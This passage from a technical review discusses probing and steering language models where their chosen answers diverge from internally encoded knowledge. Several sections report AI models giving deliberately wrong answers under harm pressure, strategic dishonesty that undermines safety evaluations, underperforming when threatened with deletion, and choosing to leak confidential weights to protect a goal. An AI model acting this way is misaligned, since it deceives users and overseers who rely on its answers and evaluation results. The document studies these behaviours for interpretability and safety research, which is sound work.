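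Repeating each question would help show whether a stated harmful purpose changes the answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B on biology and chemistry questions. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered consistently when no harmful purpose was stated, then asked each one five times with a harmful purpose. They counted the answer as changed if at least four of the five replies gave a different letter, and as unchanged if at least four gave the original letter. They excluded unclear cases and refusals.

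If Haiku were answering every two-option question at random, this procedure would count about 19% of the questions as changed, 19% as unchanged and 62% as unclear. If it were reliably avoiding the right answer on half of them, few would be unclear. Researchers would also have to swap the order of the options, because a model that always chooses A would look consistent without using what it knows.

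In Qwen3.6-27B, the harmful purpose changed the answer in 73 of 4,056 cases (1.8%). The model often reasoned that it should refuse, but then answered truthfully. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the procedure discards any question on which the purpose only made the answers erratic. Even so, Haiku's large drop clearly does not occur in every model.

Other open models appear to be much more affected. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested gave false answers more than 76% of the time in a group of settings that includes harmful questions. That group also contains chess problems in which the prompt threatens the model with deletion for playing too well, so the figure is not a rate for harmful questions alone. In one published example, the model changes its answer for the quickest way to crack passwords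 from "rainbow table" to "brute force attack" when the user wants to read a boss's email. The system message also differs between the two prompts, so the stated purpose may not be the only cause. Labelling was also difficult, and a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels across the study.

### Withholding or a misplaced refusal

Haiku could be choosing the wrong letter to keep the answer from the user. Or its training to avoid harmful content could be causing the error, because neither option is a refusal and it can only avoid the harmful-looking option by choosing the wrong one.

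Smith and colleagues use terms from animal research to draw a similar distinction. Conditioned deception is a fixed response to a cue, such as an opossum playing dead, while tactical deception, such as a poker player's bluff, depends on what the opponent will believe.

Haiku's mechanism looks more like the opossum's. "Refuse and redirect" responds to harm-related features and barely to the correctness feature. In the dog example, it would draw attention away from "chocolate" because chocolate is the harmful item, whether or not it is the right answer.

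One could test this by asking instead which of the two foods is safe for dogs. If the model avoids harmful content, it should now choose carrots, the correct answer. If it withholds the facts from a would-be poisoner, it should choose chocolate, because the correct answer would reveal which food is toxic.

The mechanism could also be more deliberate: the model may mark "chocolate" as harmful because it has already identified it as the correct answer. Information about the correct answer would then affect the process earlier, through the harm features.

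Goel and colleagues found that the same refusal feature also appears when redirecting the user makes sense, such as when a user lists medical symptoms and the model sends them to a doctor, or when a user wants a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a genuine one. The model can offer an alternative in a written reply without saying anything false, but it can't do so when it has to pick one of two options. This supports the idea that the wrong choices are misplaced refusals.

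A model can choose a wrong answer intentionally without being deceptive. Smith and colleagues gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B a question and warned that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, while a wrong one would make the project fail. They told it to reply with only a letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's goal. Smith and colleagues see this as a compromise between refusing and obeying the format, but acknowledge that Gemma may just have been unable to suppress the disclaimer. The prompt also practically suggested giving a wrong answer, and the dataset's creators later toned it down.

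The missing refusal option probably matters a great deal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model could send confidential model weights to an outsider. When the model chose from a list that included a refusal, it gave the harmful option a probability below 0.1% in all ten versions of the prompt. When it had to name an action in its own words, it chose the harmful one in all ten responses, although the prompt explicitly allowed it to refuse. A simple test would be to add "I won't answer this" to Haiku's two options. If its wrong choices come from a misplaced refusal, it should choose the new option in most of those cases.

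On current evidence, a misplaced refusal better explains Haiku's wrong choices. This may not be true of other models, since *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models give subtly wrong answers to harmful requests even when they could respond in other ways.

### Whether the choice should match the knowledge

On an ordinary exam question, a model should choose the answer it knows. When the prompt states a harmful purpose, though, restoring the link between what the model knows and what it chooses means giving the right answer to someone who has said they plan to hurt others. The recovery to 93% is useful evidence about the mechanism, but it would be a poor goal for a deployed model.

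Choosing the wrong letter is a bad safeguard, however. A vet's assistant who quotes a threatening message and asks which food the dog must avoid could conclude that chocolate is safe. With two options, a consistently wrong choice also fails to hide the correct answer, because a user who notices the pattern can take the other option. Only near-random choices hide it, and they mislead honest users about half the time.

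Choosing the wrong letter also distorts tests of dangerous knowledge. If the wording of such a test triggers the refusal mechanism, the model will look less knowledgeable than it is. An open refusal avoids these problems because it withholds the answer without stating a falsehood, and testers can count it separately from errors.

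## What probes find when the model chooses wrongly

Under harm pressure, Haiku often chose the wrong option even though its "correct answer" feature still favoured the right one. Researchers have found similar signals in open models on ordinary benchmarks, where nothing in the prompt discourages the right answer. They disagree about whether such a signal is knowledge the model failed to use.

### Two probes on the same activations

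In every layer, Park and colleagues train two linear probes on the residual stream at the end of a letter-only prompt, just before the option's symbol. The *knowledge probe* learns to predict the correct option, as given by an answer key, and the *prediction probe* learns to predict the option the model picks. Both take the same vectors as input and differ only in their training labels. To limit label and position bias, the researchers try 32 prompt formats, keep the one with the most balanced choices, and pose each question with its options in several orders.

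They compare the knowledge probe with the model in two ways. *Agreement* is the share of questions on which both give the highest probability to the same option. The *KL divergence* compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for option i and qᵢ is the probe's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In the Australian example, the model gave A to D probabilities of 53%, 4%, 40% and 3%. If a probe gives them 15%, 5%, 75% and 5%, it picks Canberra (C) while the model picks Sydney (A), and the KL divergence is 0.39. The divergence would also be 0.39 if both picked Canberra, with the model giving it 97%, the probe giving it 60%, and each splitting the rest evenly among the other options. Agreement is therefore easier to interpret than KL divergence. For Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K has a lower KL divergence than the social science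 part of MMLU (0.35 compared with 0.47), but also lower agreement (54% compared with 91%).

The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's lead is its accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Qwen: choice right | Qwen: probe's lead | Qwen: agreement | Llama: choice right | Llama: probe's lead | Llama: agreement |
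|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 19.6 | 62.1 |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 59.2 |
| BBQ-Religion | 79.6 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | 10.6 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K | 47.8 | 2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | 4.1 | 53.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 65.2 | 0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | 0.2 | 91.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | 0.2 | 98.0 |

These figures put bounds on how often the probe finds the right option when the model misses it. On TruthfulQA, Llama and its probe disagree on 37.9% of questions, and the probe's accuracy is 19.6 points higher. The probe must therefore be right and Llama wrong on 19.6 to 28.8% of questions, which is 45 to 66% of the questions Llama gets wrong. The same calculation shows that on BBQ-Age the probe is right on 73 to 87% of the questions Llama gets wrong, but on MMLU-STEM it is right on at most 10% of them.

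Low agreement between a model and its probe does not by itself mean that the probe is more accurate. Qwen agrees with its probe slightly less often on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA, but the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate than the model on GSM8K, and it is wrong in nearly half of their disagreements there, if not more. For the larger Qwen3 14B, agreement on GSM8K is 63.5%, but the model is more accurate than the probe (63.5% to 56.6%), so the low agreement is little reason to think that the model fails to use its knowledge.

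### The geometry of the gap

Each probe has one weight vector per option, the same length as the residual stream (about 4,000 numbers in these models). Park and colleagues treat each probe's weight vectors as axes of a subspace and ask whether the two probes' subspaces point the same way. Only differences between the options' weights affect the choice, so they first subtract the average weight vector from each one, which leaves at most three dimensions for four options.

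They compare the subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already matched. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(AᵀB)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The average angle is 0 degrees for identical subspaces and 90 for perpendicular ones.

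On the three benchmarks with the lowest agreement, the average angle between the two probes' subspaces was about 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and close to 90 in the late ones. Random subspaces of the same size average 88.7 degrees. The probes' readings were still related. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly the two subspaces arrange the same questions, was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most 0.2 for random subspaces. Activations do not spread evenly in all directions, so readings along two perpendicular directions can be correlated.

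The angle also correlated with the gap (one minus agreement) across eight benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama (p = 0.001) and 0.619 for Qwen (p = 0.106, not significant). In their conference slides, Park and colleagues call the near-perpendicular arrangement the "structural driver" of the gap.

A correlation between the angle and the gap can't establish that claim, and this correlation arises partly from how the two are measured. The prediction probe often matches the model's choice more than 90% of the time, so the gap is roughly the rate at which the two probes disagree. Two linear probes that read the same vector and pick different options must have different weights, so the angle and the gap measure overlapping things.

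Random subspaces are also a weaker comparison than two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the data. With about 4,000 dimensions and a few thousand training prompts, noise could produce a large angle even between those two, and an angle near 90 degrees between the knowledge and prediction probes would then mean little. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used a similar pair of probes, one for whether a mathematical problem can be solved and one for whether the model says it can. It also found separate directions, which noise could likewise help explain.

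### What a probe can learn from the dataset

Park and colleagues trained the knowledge probe on about 2,200 answered prompts for TruthfulQA and 8,800 for BBQ-Age. A probe can learn from these prompts how right options usually differ from wrong ones, even if the model does not know the answers.

Many of TruthfulQA's reference answers are paraphrases of one another, so an option that resembles no other is more likely to be correct. The decision tree that Raman and colleagues cite scored almost 80% without the questions, about the same as the knowledge probes (80.1% for Qwen and 76.3% for Llama). The comparison is rough, because Park and colleagues sampled three distractors per question, which may have separated some of the paraphrases. Their steering results hardly changed when they redrew the test distractors ten times, but the new distractors came from the same pool, so they would share any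 writing patterns in it.

More than half of Llama's errors on both BBQ sets occur because it neglects the option "undetermined". Its knowledge probes picked that option in 38 to 51% of cases, much closer than Llama's own choices to the correct share of about half. A probe could gain much of its advantage over those choices by learning from the answer key that "undetermined" is often right, which would be little evidence that Llama had detected that a particular question lacked the necessary information.

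The probe's lead is 0.2 points or less on MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge, where the effect should be clear if models often failed to use facts they had stored. This suggests that models lose very little factual knowledge between the activations and the letter they choose, at least of the kind that a linear probe can read.

Probes also transfer poorly between datasets, as Park and colleagues found for most pairs of benchmarks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, concluded from similar results that models' signals for truth are specific to particular skills rather than universal. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction for each dataset from the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. In two small models, the directions for ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA were almost perpendicular.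 The ARC direction helped on some MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. These results could mean that models represent correctness separately for each kind of task, or that the probes learned the quirks of each dataset.

Armstrong and colleagues report that their direction beat the model by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. However, they scored the model by the probability of each answer's text, without showing it the list of options, so the result does not compare the direction with the model's option choice. The paper has also appeared under a more cautious title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

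In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly. To check whether the probes relied on the model's own knowledge, they compared probes trained on its activations with probes trained on another model's. On standard evaluations, probes trained on the model's own activations did no better than the others. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge.

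Such probes can also succeed by recognising hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that activations added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But the activations still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

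### What the output already contains

By 2023, researchers had observed that probes can disagree with models' answers, and some took this as a sign that models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, published that year, Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that probes were often more accurate only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they had more answers that were both confident and correct.

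Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for types of argument missing from its training data. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

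Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the output. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" separated the same valid and invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for every conclusion, so the model always said yes. Raising the threshold above zero increased accuracy to 81% without using the activations. In Qwen3 8B, the probe's advantage was smaller, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980 for the logits.

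Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance:

- the logits rank the answers well, but the model's threshold is in the wrong place;
- a probe ranks them well and the logits do not, so the information fails to reach the output;
- neither ranks them well, so there is no sign that the model worked out the answer.

Another test used a task without clues in the wording. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether it ends at a stated position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5. With the moves included, the probe reached 0.58 on long paths and the logits reached 0.54, so the model had barely followed the ant. On short paths they reached 0.70 and 0.59, so the probe found some information that the output did not reflect.

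In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in free answers. When the model wrote a wrong answer, the correct one was often among its likely candidates.

Park and colleagues compare the probe with the option the model picks, which may not make the best use of the model's option logits. On BBQ, Llama might rank the options sensibly apart from a constant bias against "undetermined". Balancing the option letters would not remove this bias, because it concerns the option's content. A fairer baseline would be the model's own logits plus a fixed bonus for "undetermined", fitted on the probe's training questions.

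### The case for unused knowledge

Park and colleagues have reasonable grounds for their interpretation, because the probes' tiny leads on MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge show that training on an answer key does not by itself make a linear probe better than the model. They suggest that on TruthfulQA and BBQ, models override what they have encoded because they are biased toward definite answers. They also suggest that on GSM8K, models trained to write out intermediate steps can't make full use of their activations when they have to answer at once.

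Some transfers between datasets also worked. Steering with the TruthfulQA probes raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, although the two tests use different symbols and different numbers of options. A rule about paraphrased options in TruthfulQA should not help on BBQ, but a general preference for cautious answers might help on both.

The gap between the probe and the model on TruthfulQA shrinks as models grow, from 22.2 points in Qwen3 4B to 14.2 in the 14B version and 9.6 in the 32B version. Between the 4B and 32B versions, the probe gained about 10 points while the model gained 23. Park and colleagues infer that small models encode much of what large ones do but are worse at using it. However, a probe that relied on how the options were written would also improve little with scale, so these results don't rule out that explanation.

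Better evidence comes from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), in which a model had to output one of about 50 candidate values. When the model chose wrongly, a probe on its final layer picked the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. With so many candidates, a probe relying on a pattern as simple as "undetermined is often right" could hardly be that accurate.

Steering might seem to settle the dispute. Park and colleagues' method, KAPPA, shifts the activations to match the knowledge probe's reading and does change the model's choices. But if the reading came from a quirk of the benchmark, feeding it back into the model would raise the benchmark score just the same. Four other controls would be more informative:

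- train a probe on the options without the question, which Park and colleagues do not report;
- test the knowledge probe on similar questions with options written by other people;
- train it on another model's activations for the same prompts;
- give the model's own option logits the benefit of the same labelled examples.

A knowledge probe that kept most of its lead under all four controls would be good evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. The first control is the most urgent on TruthfulQA.

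### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge more strictly in *Inside-Out*. They take many possible answers to a question and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring method's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which it scores the correct answer higher. If it gets 18 of 20 pairs right, its knowledge is 0.9. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations does clearly better than every score based on its output probabilities. Because the measure only compares answers to the same question, a misplaced threshold or a hard question can't produce the difference.

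The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the true answer if it was missing. One output score was the probability of writing the answer, and another was the probability of "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear classifier trained on other questions. In all three models, the internal score ranked more pairs of right and wrong answers correctly than the output scores did. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

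All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in any of the samples.

Part of this result could come from how the true answer entered the list. It is always a real name in the dataset's spelling, while the model may have invented some of its wrong answers, and a classifier might detect that difference. The classifier would also struggle with some errors, since Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the activations for one kind of false answer largely overlap with those for true ones.

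Like the weakly learned facts that Davidson and colleagues studied, hidden knowledge of this sort should mostly cause reverse mismatches. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) shows that a model can still be far from writing an answer that a probe can read. In most of the models tested, raising the score of the answer's first token got that token selected in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

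### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

Many models explain before they choose, which suggests that the explanation shapes the choice. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether the answer is already present before the first word of reasoning. Five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered four kinds of yes/no question, with "yes" and "no" randomly assigned to options A and B.

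To build the probe, the researchers averaged the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:" for questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other. They predicted the model's final answer to a new question by measuring how closely the question's activations lined up with the resulting vector. The AUC was at least 0.98 for all five models on whether a sentence contains an anachronism and whether an action is socially acceptable. It was 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most.

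Written reasoning can overturn an answer that a probe could predict in advance. The researchers took correct responses and replaced the reasoning with a version that contained an error and supported the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probe could predict the original answers almost perfectly, the models then changed their answer in 52 to 78% of cases.

For the causal test, Cox and colleagues added multiples of the probe vector to the activations at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had answered correctly. This flipped the answer in more than half of cases. Random perpendicular vectors of the same length flipped fewer answers, especially in the two largest models. At high strengths, the random vectors' flip rate approached 50%, as would be expected if the model had broken down and was guessing.

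GPT-5-mini then labelled the explanations that accompanied the wrong answers. In some, the model invented a premise that supported its new answer. One model, told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, wrote that Ada finished above Mel and concluded that Ada had won. In others, steering produced a mismatch within a single response, where the premises were still correct but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest" as implausible.

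Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show that the model could still reason, and that the correct ones show that steering can change the answer without going through the explanation. But in a random sample of 200 labelled explanations, 54% had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Another 24% had invented premises with a valid conclusion, and 20% had correct premises with an invalid conclusion. Many of the flips therefore probably happened because the model's reasoning broke down. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final letter, so it could have changed the choice then. Changing the activations only at the colon would better test whether the early signal determines the answer.

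Another difficulty is that probes reading activations partway through the reasoning may pick up the next word rather than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5 4B puzzles with several candidate answers and read the activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe could identify the name the model was about to write 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer scored 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer could not be read sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but could be read with 86% accuracy one token before.

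This does not hold everywhere. In Qwen3 8B with thinking mode on, Han and colleagues could decode the model's final answer to MMLU questions much better than the next candidate. The model, task and probe had all changed, so they could not tell which change was responsible. Cox and colleagues' probe largely avoids the problem because it reads the activations before the reasoning begins.

However, their results may not extend to models trained to reason at length. In OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the early probe had an AUC above 0.9 only on the anachronism questions. Even on those questions, steering along the probe vector flipped barely more answers than steering in a random direction.

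## Steering that moves the choice towards the correct answer

Goel and colleagues restored most of Haiku's correct choices under harm pressure by weakening a single refusal feature. Ordinary benchmark questions have no such obvious feature to target, so researchers try to push the activations directly towards the right answer. Some add the same vector on every question, and others calculate a separate change for each one.

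### Adding the same vector every time

The simplest method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used questions with two options, one showing a behaviour such as flattering the user and the other showing its opposite. They ran each question twice, ending the prompt once with each option's letter, and saved the residual stream at that letter. For a given layer, the steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

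v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation at the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and aᵢ⁻ is the activation at the other letter. On a new prompt, the researchers add v at every token position after the user's text to strengthen the behaviour, or subtract it to weaken the behaviour.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so the effect of the question's topic cancels out. The difference between the letters themselves also cancels if option A shows the behaviour about as often as option B does.

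These vectors come entirely from A/B questions, so the researchers tested whether the vectors also affect free text. They removed the options from held-out questions (for sycophancy, they wrote new open-ended questions) and had GPT-4 rate out of 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
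|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a smaller reward now | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Accepting changes to its goals | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Five of the seven behaviours moved as intended in both directions. Refusal hardly moved, and coordination rose whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. Fine-tuning the model to pick the sycophantic letter did not carry over to free text, where the rating fell from 0.58 to 0. Larger multiples of the vectors had more effect but made the text worse.

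Using these vectors to weaken a bad behaviour doesn't necessarily make a model choose more correct answers. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised TruthfulQA scores slightly. But subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama 2 13B Chat lowered the average probability of the correct letter on two-option MMLU questions from 0.63 to 0.57.

A slightly older method, inference-time intervention, targets truthfulness. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to find a few attention heads whose activations separated true answers from false ones. They then shifted those activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. This made models more truthful on adversarial questions with little loss of fluency. CAA changes the residual stream instead, without searching for heads.

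### Letters and free text under the same vector

Two studies from 2026 tested CAA vectors on both option choices and free text. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested three of the published vectors on Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector strongly shifted choices towards the refusing letter but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic but did not shift choices towards the sycophantic letter. Steering strength differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the contrast.

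Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the layer and strength for each vector using A/B questions and three capability tests, then kept them fixed. The four models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated their free answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. Refusal fell when its vector was subtracted but did not rise when it was added. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether its vector was added or subtracted. The study used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the ratings against human ones, but the overall results agree with those of Gao and colleagues. A shift in the chosen letters is poor evidence of a shift in free answers, and vice versa.

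Factual questions pose another problem for a fixed vector. The correct option changes from question to question but the vector doesn't, so it can't contain the answer. At best it changes how later layers use what the model has already computed. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever of the correct and wrong answers already had more probability. In a mismatch the wrong option is already ahead, so a vector like this would tend to reinforce the error.

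A vector can also encode an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, a vector that encodes the meaning "expected" should favour A. Averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors instead pushed more strongly towards the original letter under all five reassignments. On the paper's log-likelihood scale, the push was 3.0 to 4.1 towards the original letter and −1.0 to 2.2 towards the original meaning. An intervention in the style of Kenneth Li and colleagues showed the same pattern in three models.

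The result seems to depend on the depth of the layer. With vectors of equal length, the old letter had the advantage three quarters of the way through the models, but the meaning had a slight advantage halfway through. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 of 32, where this problem may be smaller. The dataset matters too, because on a different set of moral judgements the vectors mostly followed the meaning.

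### KAPPA: a separate change for each question

Park and colleagues use KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment) to look for the smallest change to the activation that makes the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's scores, instead of using a fixed vector.

Let h be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Each probe gives every option a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant:

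- prediction scores: p = Pᵀh + b
- knowledge scores: k = Kᵀh + c

The matrices P and K have one column of weights per option. KAPPA looks for the new activation h′ that is closest to h and satisfies

Pᵀh′ + b = k

Subtracting the equation for the original prediction scores leaves a condition on the change d = h′ − h:

Pᵀd = k − p

Any part of d that is perpendicular to all the columns of P would leave the prediction scores unchanged and only make d longer. The shortest d is therefore a combination of those columns, d = Pm for some list of multipliers m. Putting this into the condition gives PᵀPm = k − p, so m = (PᵀP)⁻¹(k − p), and the new activation is

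h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(k − p)

The inverse exists as long as no column of P is a linear combination of the others. It corrects for overlap between the options' weights, since raising the score of A may also raise the score of B.

In an invented example with two options, h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.5). The prediction scores for A and B are the first two coordinates, 2.0 and 0.5, so the model picks A. The knowledge probe uses only the third coordinate. Its score for A is 1.8 minus that coordinate, which is 0.3, and its score for B is the coordinate itself, 1.5, so B scores higher.

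The columns of P are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so PᵀP is the identity matrix. The prediction scores have to change by (0.3 − 2.0, 1.5 − 0.5) = (−1.7, 1.0), so the new activation is h′ = (0.3, 1.5, 1.5). B now has the higher prediction score, and the choice changes from A to B if the later layers base it on these scores. The third coordinate, which the knowledge probe reads, stays the same.

For their published results, Park and colleagues multiply the knowledge scores by a factor α before matching them, with α = 30 when they change one layer and α = 10 when they change three or six. In the example, α = 30 would give h′ = (9, 45, 1.5). The options would keep the same ranking, but the change would be about 23 times as long as with α = 1. KAPPA still makes the smallest change that reaches its target, but the target is far from the knowledge probe's actual scores.

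The researchers use validation questions to choose the layers. They keep the layers where the prediction probe matches the model's choice more than 85% of the time, then select the consecutive ones among them where the knowledge probe is most accurate. They apply the change at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generates.

### How much the choices improve

Park and colleagues compare KAPPA with CAA and with DoLa, which adjusts the output by contrasting the logits from different layers and does not change the activations. Their CAA vector is the average difference in activations between prompts ending in the correct option and prompts ending in a random wrong one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on TruthfulQA.

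| Model | No steering | DoLa | CAA | KAPPA, one layer | KAPPA, six layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 85.8 |

In Llama, six-layer KAPPA closes about 86% of the gap between the model and its knowledge probe. It closes only 25% in Qwen2.5 7B, 22% in Qwen3 4B and 43% in Qwen3 14B. It is unclear why Llama responds so much better. DoLa makes almost no difference in any of the four models.

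KAPPA's lead over CAA depends on the steering strength used for each method. When both change a single layer, CAA does slightly better in all three Qwen models and in Mistral 7B (52.8% against 51.0%). Raising α from 30 to 80 lifts one-layer KAPPA above CAA in all four, for example to 64.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. But Park and colleagues ran CAA only at one layer and at a fixed strength, so a stronger CAA vector might also have done better. The main evidence for calculating a separate change for each question comes from Llama, where one-layer KAPPA was 5.5 points ahead before α was raised.

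KAPPA still helps in a larger model. In Qwen3 32B, changing one layer with α = 80 raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 79.5% to 84.0%.

The next table gives the percentage of correct choices on other benchmarks, with KAPPA applied to six layers. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which Park and colleagues divide into algorithmic and language tasks.

| Benchmark | Llama: no steering | Llama: KAPPA | Llama: probe | Qwen2.5: no steering | Qwen2.5: KAPPA | Qwen2.5: probe |
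|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| BBQ-Religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| BBH, language | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| MMLU social sciences | 74.0 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 79.0 |

The gains on reasoning tasks are small because the probes are only slightly more accurate than the models. This matters most on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 7B's best steered score with options there is 49.6%, using one-layer KAPPA, far below the 91.6% it scores when answering freely. If both tests used the same problems, at least 42% of them would still be mismatches after steering. When the model doesn't write out its working, its activations apparently don't contain the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

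The number of layers changed also affects accuracy, in ways that are hard to predict. On BBQ-Religion, Llama scores 76.5% when KAPPA changes three layers but 68.8% when it changes six. On MMLU social sciences, where the probe is no more accurate than the model, six-layer KAPPA lowers Llama's score by 3.5 points. Anyone using the method would have to choose the number of layers on separate validation questions, because reporting the best of several test results would overstate the gain.

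All these gains are net, so Llama's 16.8-point gain on TruthfulQA could come from about 17 corrections and no disruptions per 100 questions, or from 25 corrections and 8 disruptions.

### Following the probe

KAPPA moves the choice towards the knowledge probe's prediction even when that prediction is wrong, so it can raise agreement between the probe and the model while lowering the model's accuracy. This happened with Qwen3 14B on GSM8K, where the probe is less accurate than the model. One-layer KAPPA raised agreement by about 10 points, but the model's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 53.0%.

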